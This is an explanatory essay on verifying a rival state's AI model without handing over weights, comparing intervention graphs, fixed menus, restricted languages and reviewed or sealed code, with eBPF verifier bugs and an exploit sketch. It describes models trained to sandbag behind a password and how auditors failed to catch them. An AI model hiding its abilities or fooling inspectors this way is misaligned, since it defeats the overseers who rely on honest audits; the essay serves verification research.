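# Restricted intervention languages or arbitrary inspector code: choosing an interface for verifying a rival state's AI model

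## Inspecting a rival state's model without receiving its weights

States that agree to limit what their AI models can do need a way to check each other's models. Handing over a copy would be simplest, but a state is unlikely to do that with a model it values, because its rival would then have the model. The alternative is to leave the model where it is and send the test to it. The inspector (the state that designs the test, or a body acting for it) writes instructions. The owner (the state whose model is under inspection, or its developer) runs them on its own machines and sends back a result.

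The inspector could write those instructions in a small language that permits only listed operations, so the owner can check them before anything runs. The alternative is ordinary program code, which can express any test but is much harder to check.

Suppose an inspector suspects that a developer has trained a model to hide its ability to plan a serious cyberattack. Asking the model to plan one may not reveal the ability, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a subject unless a password appears in the question. If the password is five words picked at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10^20 passwords to try.

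In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built models that hid abilities and asked a second team to find them. In the harder of two rounds, the auditors had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were hiding abilities. They could question the models and look at their internal numbers, but not retrain them. They caught one of the two hiders, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest models. Random guessing would have classified more models correctly on average. Hiding was hardest to detect when a model had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. One team of auditors and ten models over the two rounds are too few to give an error rate. Still, the set-up resembles an inspection between rivals fairly well, because the team that trained the models was trying to fool the auditors.

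*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite record of questions and answers cannot single out one model, because models that differ under untested conditions can produce the same record. Adding internal states to the record may rule out some of these models, but not necessarily enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by the confidence they support. It similarly concludes that an audit that lasts a few weeks and relies mainly on question-and-answer access cannot detect intentional concealment.

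### Weights, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives and passes new ones to the next. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token that could follow. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer combines its inputs. Training sets them, and they stay the same afterward, whatever anyone types. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute along the way, and they change with every input.

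Take a toy layer with two weights, 2 and −1. Give it the inputs 3 and 1, and it computes 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. Give it 1 and 1, and it computes 1. The 5 and the 1 are activations. Anyone who knows both pairs of inputs and both activations can solve two equations and recover the weights, which is the owner's problem in miniature. (Real layers have millions of weights and extra steps that make the algebra much harder.)

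Activations are useful to an inspector because a model that can answer a question but withholds the answer presumably computes something that a model that can't answer it does not, and this difference may be detectable in the activations. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as deception, from activations. In the auditing game, probes correctly indicated deception in one of the hiding models across many tasks. They also raised false alarms, because the opposing team had trained some models to have odd habits, such as using double negatives.

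An intervention means reading or changing activations during a run to see how the model's behaviour depends on them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with Llama 3.1 8B, an openly published model. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the model normally continues with "truth", but setting three activations in one layer to 10 makes it continue with "lie". This change shows that the answer depends on those activations, whereas observing them could show at most that they vary with the answer. An inspector might similarly alter a suspect model's activations to see whether a missing ability appears without the password.

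*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards. But interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers mean, does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. In the auditing game, the most effective method was a little retraining, rather than questioning or probing. Training on a single correct worked answer brought every model that was hiding its abilities up to full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so detection remained unreliable. Because retraining changes weights, even if only in a temporary copy, an interface that could only read and edit activations would exclude it.

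### What each side fears

The owner's first fear is theft of the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. A thief would avoid these costs but would still need computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (its layout of layers and connections), which the weights themselves may reveal. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, which helps the owner because a transfer of that size is easier to notice and stop.

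Unlike weights, design secrets such as techniques and know-how can be compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND. They are also worth stealing, because better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

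Another risk is sabotage. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists tampering with the model among the risks of deeper access. A rival's program running on the owner's machines could in principle do worse, for instance by mapping the network around the model. Companies usually protect themselves with measures such as non-disclosure agreements and letters of engagement, which would do little to restrain a foreign intelligence service.

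The inspector fears that its tests will be too weak, and the auditing game gives it reason to. It also fears that the owner will prepare for them. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that an owner who knows the detailed content of a test can "teach to the test" and pass while defying its purpose. Finally, the inspector fears that the owner will veto its tests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that in the deployments studied, the owner could approve or deny every research question. The paper suggests legislation as a backstop, but no legislature has authority over both rival states.

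The owner's natural defence against theft and sabotage is a pre-run audit, in which it checks each submitted test before running it. But the audit also shows the owner what the inspector is looking for and gives it a chance to refuse the test.

An inspector might also worry that the owner will run the test on some other model or invent the result. One proposed remedy, from Harack, is for the owner to commit cryptographically to its computations, to be checked later in a data centre that both sides oversee. Because the problem arises whatever notation the inspector writes in, we assume from here on that every result is computed faithfully on the model the owner declared.

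### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gave a name to using a model without possessing it. Shevlane defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, set up to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting round the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. Shevlane started from the view that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and that a developer can let others use the tool while keeping the file. Shevlane was mainly concerned with public misuse, but already suggested letting academics run interpretability tests on a private model without receiving a copy.

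In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what access outside researchers need. They reviewed 66 safety papers, interviewed 12 researchers and called on developers to build "research APIs", interfaces through which outsiders could send experiments to a company's models. Interpretability was the hardest case. One interviewee wanted "full code access to the model". Another thought that some experiments could map a model's workings without anyone learning the actual numbers inside it. Bucknall and Trager give some support to the second view, noting that an experimenter can suppress part of a model without knowing its original values, or train a probe on activations without seeing them. Their core features for a research API did not include access to activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues later offered their own system as an answer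 to the call for research APIs.

Nearly all of this work concerns companies and independent researchers. A study of secure access from RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, covers only private evaluators and excludes government regulators, including foreign ones. Brundage and colleagues do consider verification between the United States and China. In January 2026 they judged that "treaty-grade" audits were not yet feasible, but might become so in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

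### Five ways to write the request

Writers on access usually sort it by depth. In the version that Charnock and colleagues use, black-box access means questions and answers, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access covers activations in full along with custom retraining. Depth says how far into the model an inspector may reach. It leaves open how the inspector writes the request, and there the designs run from tight to loose:

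1. A fixed menu of calls. The inspector picks from a handful of commands and supplies the data. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a commercial service for further training of openly published models, has commands for computing how the weights should change, applying the change, generating text and saving the state of the work.
2. A declarative graph. The inspector sends an intervention graph, a finite list of permitted operations and the connections between them, as data and not as a program. It might amount to "take this layer's input, set these three entries to 10, return the next word". The owner's own software carries out each step.
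3. A restricted programming language. The inspector can write functions and loops, but the language lacks the means to do certain things. Starlark, a cut-down relative of Python that engineers use to describe how to build software, cannot reach files or the network. The documentation of Bazel, the build tool it came from, also rules out recursion, in which a function calls itself. Starlark was not made for inspecting models, but it shows how much of an ordinary language can survive the cuts.
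4. Arbitrary code that people review. In a 2023 project that Beers and Toner describe, outside researchers studied the recommendations of the French video platform Dailymotion. They developed their program on mock data and submitted it with an explanation, and the company reviewed the proposal before letting the program run on the real records.
5. Arbitrary code that the owner does not read. It runs in a sealed environment, a machine or site from which only approved outputs can leave, whatever happens inside. OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the Dailymotion system, was working in 2025 on letting researchers keep their code private.

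A restricted language here means any notation that can express only operations fixed in advance, including the menu, the graph and the cut-down programming language. Arbitrary code is a program in a general-purpose language such as Python, with no limit on what it may compute. Some arrangements combine features, as when the UK institute and the AI company Anthropic tried out a joint evaluation. Both approved the code before it ran inside an enclave, a processor region that hides its contents from the machine's operator.

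### What the inspector can say, what the owner can check, what may leave

The list raises three separate questions: which tests the notation can express (its expressiveness), what the owner can establish by checking a test beforehand, and which results may leave the site. Treating the list as a single scale from safe to useful conflates them.

A restricted intervention language can still release a lot of information. Suppose a graph contains only one operation, "save the output of this layer". If the layer outputs 8,000 numbers per token, at 16 bits each, running the graph on a 1,000-token document returns 128 million bits, or 16 megabytes. Tinker also offers only a few operations, yet its customers can download the weights of the models they train. That does little harm when the original model is public, but it would be unacceptable for a secret one.

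In the opposite case, the inspector can run a Python program of any complexity, but its only permitted output is yes or no. Each run releases one bit through the approved channel. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so copying them out directly at a thousand runs a day would take more than 20 million years. An output budget, which caps the bits released per test and in total, can therefore protect the weights even when the inspector's code is unrestricted, provided that the approved channel is the only way out. It protects design secrets far less well, since seven yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal the exact number of layers in a model with fewer than 128.

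If the inspector submits a graph, the owner can check it by going through a finite list of familiar operations and seeing what each one reads, changes and returns. With arbitrary code, the owner must either rely on reviewers, who may miss something, or leave the code unread and rely on the sealed environment to contain it. The inspector benefits when the owner does not need to read the test, because the owner then has less chance to prepare for it and fewer grounds for refusing it.

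## How an intervention graph describes an experiment

The best-documented intervention graphs come from a system that American academics built to share large models with one another. Researchers write experiments in a Python package called NNsight, and a service called NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric) hosts the model and runs the experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented both at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. In an inspection, the inspector would write the experiments and the model's owner would run the server.

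The system's designers were worried about the cost of studying large models, not about secrecy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and found that researchers were studying much smaller models than developers were releasing. The typical released model was 2.7 times as large as the typical studied one in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large in 2024. Few university groups have the hardware to run a model with hundreds of billions of weights. NDIF keeps one copy loaded and lets many researchers run experiments on it. Graphs make this sharing safe, whereas Anthropic's internal tool Garcon needs a separate copy of the model for each user because it runs arbitrary code.

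### Variables, operations, getters and setters

We can draw a model's run as a graph with two kinds of node. A variable node holds a value, such as a list of activations. An apply node performs an operation, such as multiplying that list by some weights. Arrows lead from each variable node to the apply nodes that use it, and from each apply node to the variable node that holds its result. We call the set of variable nodes V and the set of apply nodes A.

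An intervention graph has variable and apply nodes of its own, V′ and A′, and two kinds of arrow connect it to the model:

- A getter runs from some v in V to some a′ in A′. It brings one of the model's values into the experiment.
- A setter runs from some v′ in V′ to some a in A. It makes one of the model's operations use the experiment's value in place of the original.

The toy layer with weights 2 and −1 computes v₁ = 5 from inputs 3 and 1. Suppose the model's next operation, a₂, doubles its input, so v₂ = 10. To see what happens if the activation is one higher, an experimenter uses a getter from v₁ to a new operation, a′₁, which adds 1 and produces v′₁ = 6. A setter then runs from v′₁ to a₂, so the model doubles 6 instead of 5 and v₂ becomes 12.

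The combined graph, with both sets of nodes and all the getters and setters, must have no cycles, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the same node. In the toy case, a setter from v₂ to a₂ would create a cycle, because a₂ could not run until v₂ was available, which happens only after a₂ has run.

For a language model, the rule means that an experiment can use a value from an early layer to change a later one, but cannot do the reverse in the same pass. The reverse takes two passes, one to read the later layer and another to change the earlier one. NNsight lets a researcher bundle several passes into a "session" and send them to the server as one request. Values from the first pass can then stay on the server until the second pass uses them. An owner would like this feature because the inspector doesn't have to receive an activation to reuse it.

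### The three-neuron test, step by step

The experiment that turns "truth" into "lie" is small enough to write out in full. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B contains a block that expands a list of numbers, transforms the longer list and shrinks it again. The shrinking step has the label down_proj, and researchers often call the numbers that enter it neurons. The experiment picks three of them in layer 16 (counting from 0) and sets them to 10. As a graph it has five steps:

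1. Get the input of down_proj in layer 16.
2. Select entries 394, 5,490 and 8,929 of that input.
3. Set those entries to 10.
4. Get the model's final output.
5. Save that output.

Steps 1 and 4 use getters, and step 3 writes to the model through a setter.

The researcher writes a few lines of what looks like ordinary Python, and NNsight records them to build this list, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe. Inside a marked block of code, the model's activations are only placeholders, and an operation on a placeholder adds a node to the graph without computing anything. For this, the researcher's machine needs only a skeleton of the model, which contains the names and sizes of its parts but not the learned weights. An optional check runs the graph on dummy data of the right dimensions, which catches mistakes such as lists of mismatched length before the real model starts.

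At the end of the block, NNsight writes the graph as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and sends it to NDIF. The Python code stays on the researcher's machine. NDIF queues the request and passes it to the processors that hold the model. Very large models span several processors. In that case, the first processor sends the graph to the others, and all of them wait for the complete graph before starting. When the graph uses a value that is split across processors, NDIF gathers the pieces, applies the operation and splits the result again. The researcher therefore does not need to know how the model is distributed across the hardware, and a secretive owner would not have to explain it.

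NDIF then attaches hooks, which are interruptions at chosen points in the run, to the parts of the model that the graph names. Layers 0 to 15 run as usual. Just before down_proj in layer 16, a hook starts steps 1 to 3, which overwrite three numbers. The model multiplies the altered list by its usual weights and continues through the remaining layers, which the experiment does not change directly. A second hook passes the final output to steps 4 and 5. NDIF deletes each intermediate value as soon as no remaining node needs it, unless the value is saved, and returns only saved values to the researcher.

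The saved output contains a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, at every position in the prompt, and the researcher's own machine gets the word "lie" by picking the highest score after the last word. At 16 bits a score, the server returns about a megabyte for a four-word prompt. If the researcher had picked the highest score inside the recorded block, the graph would have been slightly longer, but the server could have returned only the token's number, which takes 17 bits. Both versions test the same thing, but the first releases several hundred thousand times as much data. An owner would presumably insist on the second.

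The test uses only one prompt, which is enough to illustrate the notation but not to show that those three neurons have anything to do with truth in general.

### What researchers could write as a graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that, at publication, NNsight had wrapped 217 tensor operations, which lets it record each one as a node. (A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions.) They argue that NNsight can express any experiment a researcher could write in PyTorch, the Python library on which it builds. That claim is bold, given that the developers later moved to ordinary Python, but NNsight could certainly express a wide range of experiments.

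One example in the paper moves an activation from one prompt to another, a technique called activation patching. The first prompt is "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the second is the same sentence about the Louvre. The model processes both together. The graph copies the layer 5 activations at the last token of "Colosseum" over those at the last token of "Louvre". The model then completes the sentence about the Louvre with "Rome" instead of "Paris", so by layer 5 those activations carry enough information about the landmark to determine the city. An inspector might try something similar with a suspect model, copying activations from a question it answers well into one it appears unable to answer.

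Graphs could also include gradients, which measure how much a chosen score would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. Some interpretability methods use them to estimate the effects of many edits at once instead of running each edit separately. An experiment could read or change gradients, and one published example sets the gradient of one layer to zero and doubles that of another.

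Gradients allow an experiment to update weights, and sessions allow it to run training loops. The longest example trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The adapter learns the trivial task of producing "Paris" after a meaningless prompt, from 100 identical training pairs in batches of ten. For each batch, the server runs the model with the adapter in place, measures the error, computes gradients and adjusts the adapter. The server creates the adapter's weights and sends them to the researcher when training ends. Another example gives code for training a probe on the 405-billion-parameter model, but it trains on five placeholder words and so demonstrates only the syntax.

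These loops matter for inspection because a little retraining best exposed hidden abilities in the auditing game. NNsight's graphs could in principle express that test, although nobody has shown that an inspector can use them to catch a model that hides its abilities. A training loop also makes the graph more complicated for the owner to check. The graph is still a finite list, but the server runs parts of it many times, and the last steps run on a slightly different model from the first.

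### A fixed menu of calls

Tinker, the commercial training service, offers much less. No call listed in *TrainingClient*, Thinking Machines' reference page for its training commands, reads or sets an activation, so a customer can't request the three-neuron test. The customer supplies data and chooses a loss, the formula that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 202* covers four built-in losses, which the customer selects by name. An owner could review such a request quickly, since only the data and a few settings vary. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, as Thinking Machines explains, so an inspector with a similar menu could still attempt the brief retraining that worked in the auditing game, but couldn't examine individual neurons.

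Customers who need a different loss can write one in Python, and the way Tinker handles this is instructive. According to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions*, the customer's function never goes to the server. The server first runs the model and returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in question. Call them ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on. The customer's machine computes the loss L from them, along with the slopes gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, which measure how L changes with each ℓᵢ. It sends back only the slopes. The server then runs the model again with a simple substitute loss,

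S = g₁ℓ₁ + g₂ℓ₂ + …,

treating each gᵢ as a fixed number. By the chain rule, S has the same gradient with respect to the weights as L does, so the training step comes out the same. If L is ℓ² and the server reports ℓ = −3, for example, the customer returns a slope of −6, and the server trains on −6ℓ.

The extra pass raises the computation by half and can triple the time, but it lets the customer run a formula of any complexity while the server only multiplies and adds. An inspector could keep part of its test private in the same way, but the owner would have to release the log probabilities. The method doesn't extend to activations, because custom losses have access only to the model's log probabilities. The current reference page also describes custom losses that run on the server in a single pass, which makes Tinker a less pure example of a menu than it was.

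### How fast the graphs ran

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the same experiments on their own computing cluster and through NDIF. The table gives the average times for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Model and task | Own cluster | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, loading the model | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| 8B, activation patching | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| 70B, loading the model | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 70B, activation patching | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

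NDIF saves loading time because it already has the model in memory. The experiment itself took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds longer remotely than locally. A separate series of runs with OPT, an older family of open models, shows a similar pattern. At 66 billion parameters, the run took 1.9 seconds locally and 2.7 seconds through NDIF.

These figures include both network delays and the time added by the graph. The 2024 version of the paper compared NNsight with other Python tools on one machine, which leaves out the network delays. Activation patching on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 2.4 seconds with NNsight and 2.3 with two of the other tools. A heavier experiment using gradients took 6.9 seconds with NNsight, compared with 5.1. So recording an experiment as a graph adds little time, though it adds more when the experiment touches many layers.

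The comparison with Petals matters more for an inspection. Petals spreads a model over volunteers' computers and leaves the researcher's own calculations on the researcher's machine, so activations have to travel there and back. NDIF does these calculations next to the model, which saves time and keeps activations on the owner's site. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that the two systems performed about equally when researchers only ran the model, but that NDIF was significantly faster once they intervened.

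NDIF's median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users in a simulation of up to 100 people sending requests to the 8-billion-parameter model at once, because the server handled requests one after another. A single inspector would not have this problem. A second or two would hardly matter anyway if officials spend hours reading each graph before it runs, and none of the benchmarks includes such a review.

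### From open weights to secret ones

NNsight gave researchers access to a model's parameters as well as its activations and gradients. With an open-weight model, there was no reason to hide the weights. An owner who adopted the system unchanged for a secret model would be accepting graphs that could read and save its weights.

The designers had secret models in mind as a later use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that NNsight cannot run proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but say companies could support the interface while keeping custody of their weights. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), their co-author Bau describes research on large open models as the first task, funded by the US National Science Foundation, and expects the same standards to serve later for safety audits. To protect closed models, Bau proposes limiting how much data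 can leave the server. Researchers would do nearly all their work there and download very little. Copying out a large model would then take the combined bandwidth of all users for months or years, and an alert operator would notice.

Whether this works depends on the size of the allowance. If each test may return a megabyte, as in the three-neuron example, copying a terabyte of weights takes a million tests, or less than three years at a thousand a day. With yes-or-no answers, it would take more than 20 million years at the same rate. Bau's argument covers bulk copying but not an inspector who works out weights from saved values. The argument comes from a proposal in a three-page memo, and the published benchmarks didn't test it.

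A graph also has to refer to the model's parts, which is a problem when the model is secret. Whoever wrote the three-neuron test had to know that the model has a layer 16, that the layer contains a step called down_proj, and that this step takes at least 8,929 numbers as input. Anyone can look this up for Llama, but the skeleton from which NNsight records a graph would reveal the number of layers in a rival's model, their widths and how they connect, all of which the owner may regard as design secrets. The owner could replace the names with neutral labels and refuse to describe the parts in between. But an inspector needs some idea of how many neurons there are to choose which ones to change, and cannot examine parts whose labels the owner withholds.

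## What an owner can check before a program runs

The case for a restricted language is that the owner can accept a test if they can check it and if a test that passes the check is safe to run. Both premises have to hold for tests written in a small language. Software engineers have more experience with checking than with judging whether a checked test is safe, though nearly all of that experience comes from outside AI.

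### Why no tool can check every program

If the inspector submits a Python program, the owner may want a tool that can determine, for any program, whether it will ever send out the weights. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no such tool can exist. Rice's theorem applies to any question about what programs do when they run, unless the answer is the same for all programs. It does not apply to questions about a program's text. A tool can always check whether a program contains the word "send", but it cannot always tell whether the program will reach that line.

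Any program P that sends nothing itself can be put inside a new program that runs P and then sends the weights. The new program sends the weights only if P finishes, so a tool that could determine whether any given program sends the weights could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, so no such tool can exist.

The theorem does not prevent an owner from checking a particular program, and many programs are easy to check. It also doesn't strictly apply to a machine with fixed memory and a one-hour limit, because such a machine has only finitely many possible states, but that alone doesn't give the owner a practical way to go through them. The time limit guarantees that the program will end, but it doesn't determine what the program does before then.

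Owners can get around the problem by using a tool that rejects some harmless programs along with the harmful ones, or by requiring a notation that makes it easy to tell whether a program is harmful. They can also require the inspector to supply a proof that the program is harmless, or have people read the code and accept that readers sometimes miss things.

### What an owner can compute from a graph

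An intervention graph lists every operation, and the owner knows the dimensions of every array in its own model, so it can compute the dimensions of each intermediate result before anything runs. For example, multiplying a 4 × 1,000 array by a 1,000 × 500 array gives a 4 × 500 array and takes 2 million multiplications, whatever numbers the arrays contain. A short program can go through the list once to find the answers to the questions below, which are given here for the test that turned "truth" into "lie".

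| Question | How the owner finds out | Three-neuron test |
|---|---|---|
| Does it end? | Each step runs once, or a fixed number of times | Yes, after five steps |
| What does it cost? | Add up the arithmetic in each step | One run of the model and very little else |
| Which layers does it touch? | Read the getters and setters | Changes layer 16, reads the final output |
| Which operations does it use? | Compare each step with the permitted list | Get, select, set and save |
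| How much does it return? | Multiply the size of each saved array by the bytes per number | About a megabyte |

Some operations make these answers less exact. If a graph keeps every activation above 10, the size of the result depends on how many activations pass that threshold, so the owner can compute only a maximum. A training loop that stops when the error is small enough has no definite limit on its compute unless the request also caps the number of rounds. An owner could refuse such operations or insist on caps.

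The check also assumes that each operation does what its name suggests, so an owner would have to examine the code behind every operation on the permitted list. That is a lot of work, but the owner does it once, not for every test. One careless addition to the list, such as an operation that loads and runs an outside file, would defeat the check.

It is much harder for the owner to establish what the returned numbers mean. For example, a graph that saves the activation of the toy layer with weights 2 and −1 returns 5 for inputs 3 and 1. For inputs 1 and 0, it returns 2, which is the first weight. The steps, the amount of computation and the number of bytes are the same in both cases. Similarly, if a graph multiplies a layer's activations by 8,000 numbers that the inspector supplies, the owner can read all of them without learning whether they are a probe for deception or a way of measuring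 some design detail.

To check a program for leaks, the owner would first have to define which facts about its model are secret, then work out what each result reveals in combination with earlier results and whatever the inspector already knows. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because the graph is finite.

### BastionLab's permitted operations

The software company Mithril Security built BastionLab for organisations such as hospitals that want outside analysts to study their records without receiving a copy. Such organisations often let analysts run Python on the owner's machines. BastionLab's *Remote data science* guide warns that an analyst could then print the records a few rows at a time, or hide the whole dataset in the weights of a neural network and take the network home. BastionLab's makers expected automatic tools to do badly at catching this, because Python is "too dynamic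 and expressive". For instance, a Python program can assemble new instructions from pieces of text while it runs, so a harmful instruction may appear nowhere in the code that the owner reads.

BastionLab therefore did not run the analyst's Python on the data. The analyst worked with a local stand-in for the table, which described the data but contained no records. Operations on the stand-in built a query, much as NNsight builds a graph, and the server accepted only operators from Polars, a library for working with tables. These included joins, means and standard deviations.

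A separate policy controlled the results. By default, analysts could download aggregate figures automatically if each group contained enough of the original rows, but they needed the owner's approval for anything else. This was sensible because a permitted operation can be harmless on many rows and harmful on a few. The mean blood pressure of 10,000 patients reveals little about any of them, but a mean taken over one patient is that patient's actual reading.

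Mithril Security has discontinued BastionLab in favour of "more effective solutions", according to a September 2023 note added to Huneau and Huynh's *Our Roadmap to Build a Simple Privacy Toolkit for Data Science Collaboration*. The company gave no security reason, so the closure is weak evidence of whether the design worked. BastionLab is useful as a worked-out design, but there is no long history of attacks on it to learn from.

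### How Linux checks small programs

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can reach all of the computer's memory. A system called eBPF lets people load small programs into the kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or monitor the machine. Because a faulty program there could expose or corrupt almost anything, the kernel checks each one with a component called the verifier before running it.

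The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes two stages. The verifier first maps the possible routes through the program and rejects any program with instructions that no route reaches. It then simulates the routes one instruction at a time. For each register (a slot that holds one number), it records whether the contents are an ordinary number, a memory address or nothing yet, and what range of values is possible. The main rules are:

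- A program may not read a register or a piece of its working memory before writing to it.
- It may read and write memory only through a valid address, and only within the permitted bounds.
- It may call only the kernel functions that Linux allows for its type of program, with arguments of the right kind.

Linux also limits the size of BPF programs. The kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives a maximum of 4,096 instructions for a program from an ordinary user, and the verifier stops after exploring a million instructions. The documentation still describes a ban on loops, but *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) reports that the current verifier explores them repeatedly.

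Because no checker can be right about every program, the verifier is meant to err on the side of rejection. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two pieces of data, one after the other, into a space of 800 bytes. The first takes n bytes and the second at most 800 − n, so they always fit. But the verifier records the second piece's start and length separately, each as a range from 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the data could end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program even though it is harmless.

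This would frustrate an inspector, since the owner might be refusing for reasons unrelated to security. Graphs with fixed array sizes largely avoid the problem because the owner's calculation is exact.

### Bugs in the checker

Wrongly accepting a program is more serious. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) explains a well-known case, listed as CVE-2022-23222 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. When an eBPF program requests memory from the kernel, it receives an address, or zero if the request fails. The verifier should forbid arithmetic on this value until the program has tested it for zero. The verifier applied this rule to a list of address types, but the developers did not add a new type introduced in Linux 5.8 to the list.

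An attacker could exploit the gap with a program that copies the returned value into a second register, adds 1 to the copy, and then tests whether the original is zero. On the path where the original is zero, the verifier records the copy as zero too, although it is actually 1. The verifier still records the copy as zero after the program multiplies it by 5,000. The program can then add the actual value, 5,000, to a valid address and reach memory outside its bounds.

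Chen and colleagues collected 2,766 eBPF defects from 2016 to 2025, of which 520 were in the verifier. Most of their records are fixes to kernel code, and many of those defects may never have been exploitable. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) counted only 56 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2023, but most of them were in the verifier.

New verifier bugs keep appearing. The Linux distributor Red Hat describes one in *CVE-2026-43009* that could make the Linux verifier skip paths it should have checked. PREVAIL, an independently written checker, had a bug that let it approve programs that destroyed half of a memory address, according to the Croatian security agency's notice *CVE-2026-53706*. Researchers have proved parts of the Linux verifier correct, but *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found no comprehensive proof of the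 whole. It called such a proof a huge undertaking, partly because developers change the verifier in every release.

Linux distributors responded by no longer relying on the verifier to protect against untrusted users. *SafeBPF* (2024) reports that most now block ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default. Red Hat rated another 2026 verifier bug, *CVE-2026-53081*, as only moderate because its main system restricts loading such programs to administrators. So the verifier mostly guards against mistakes by people the machine's owner already trusts. An inspector from a rival state is much more like the untrusted users distributors now block.

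This seems to me the most important warning from eBPF, but it may not fully apply to intervention graphs. An eBPF program can branch, compute memory addresses and do arithmetic on them, and the worst verifier bugs come from tracking all this. A graph contains no memory addresses. Its checker only has to match names against a list and multiply dimensions, so it should be far smaller and easier to get right. This is an inference, since the published tests of NNsight measured speed, not resistance to attack. The inference would also become weaker as the language grew. The 2022 vulnerability arose because an old rule didn't cover a new feature, and an inspector who asks for one more operation every few months would put the owner in the same position.

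Programs can also leak data after passing a verifier that works correctly. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) reports nine bugs in widely used eBPF programs that the verifier accepts. One was in bashreadline, a tool that records the commands people type. It set aside 84 bytes for each record, filled only part of them, and sent out all 84. After a short command, the unused bytes still contained old kernel data, including memory addresses that Linux randomises to make attacks harder. Another tool, filetop, copied about 4,000 bytes of neighbouring kernel memory along with each file name. Both programs stayed within the memory they were allowed to use, and the verifier does not check what the bytes they send out might reveal.

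### Leaving dangerous operations out

An owner can avoid some of this analysis by choosing a language that lacks the dangerous operations. Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is a restricted Python interpreter for running unreviewed code written by an AI model. It has no built-in instruction that opens a network connection or reads a file on the host machine. The owner therefore doesn't need to predict whether a program will do either, and Rice's theorem no longer matters for that question.

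The protection does not cover functions the host adds. Pydantic's *Security Model* warns that these run with the host's full authority, so one that reads any file it is given would undo the protection. In an inspection, the owner would have to supply at least one function that reads activations. The owner would then mostly need to check that function and whatever leaves the site afterwards, rather than the inspector's program.

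### A warhead test with a hidden flaw

An owner who accepts ordinary code usually needs people to read it to find out what it does, as Dailymotion's staff did before running outside researchers' programs. Reviewers can miss malicious code. The Underhanded C Contest, founded by the engineering professor Scott Craver, challenges programmers to write innocent-looking code with a hidden malicious function. In 2015 Craver ran it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, with warhead inspection as the subject.

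In the Underhanded C Contest's scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads. Each wants to confirm that the other is destroying real ones, but a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum would reveal secrets about its design. They agree to use an information barrier, an instrument that measures something secret and displays only an agreed, limited answer. A program inside it compares the warhead's spectrum with a reference and displays "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write the comparison so that it worked properly in ordinary use but accepted a fake under conditions that the inspected country could arrange. Under the contest rules, entries earned more points for short, readable code and for flaws that could pass as honest mistakes.

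*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports that about a third of the more than 40 entries used the same trick. Dividing zero by zero gives a special value, "not a number", and any test of whether it is above or below another value comes out false. If a program rejects a warhead only when its score is below a threshold, it will accept a fake whose score is "not a number". The judges mostly passed over these entries, partly because experienced programmers tend to notice a division that lacks a check for zero.

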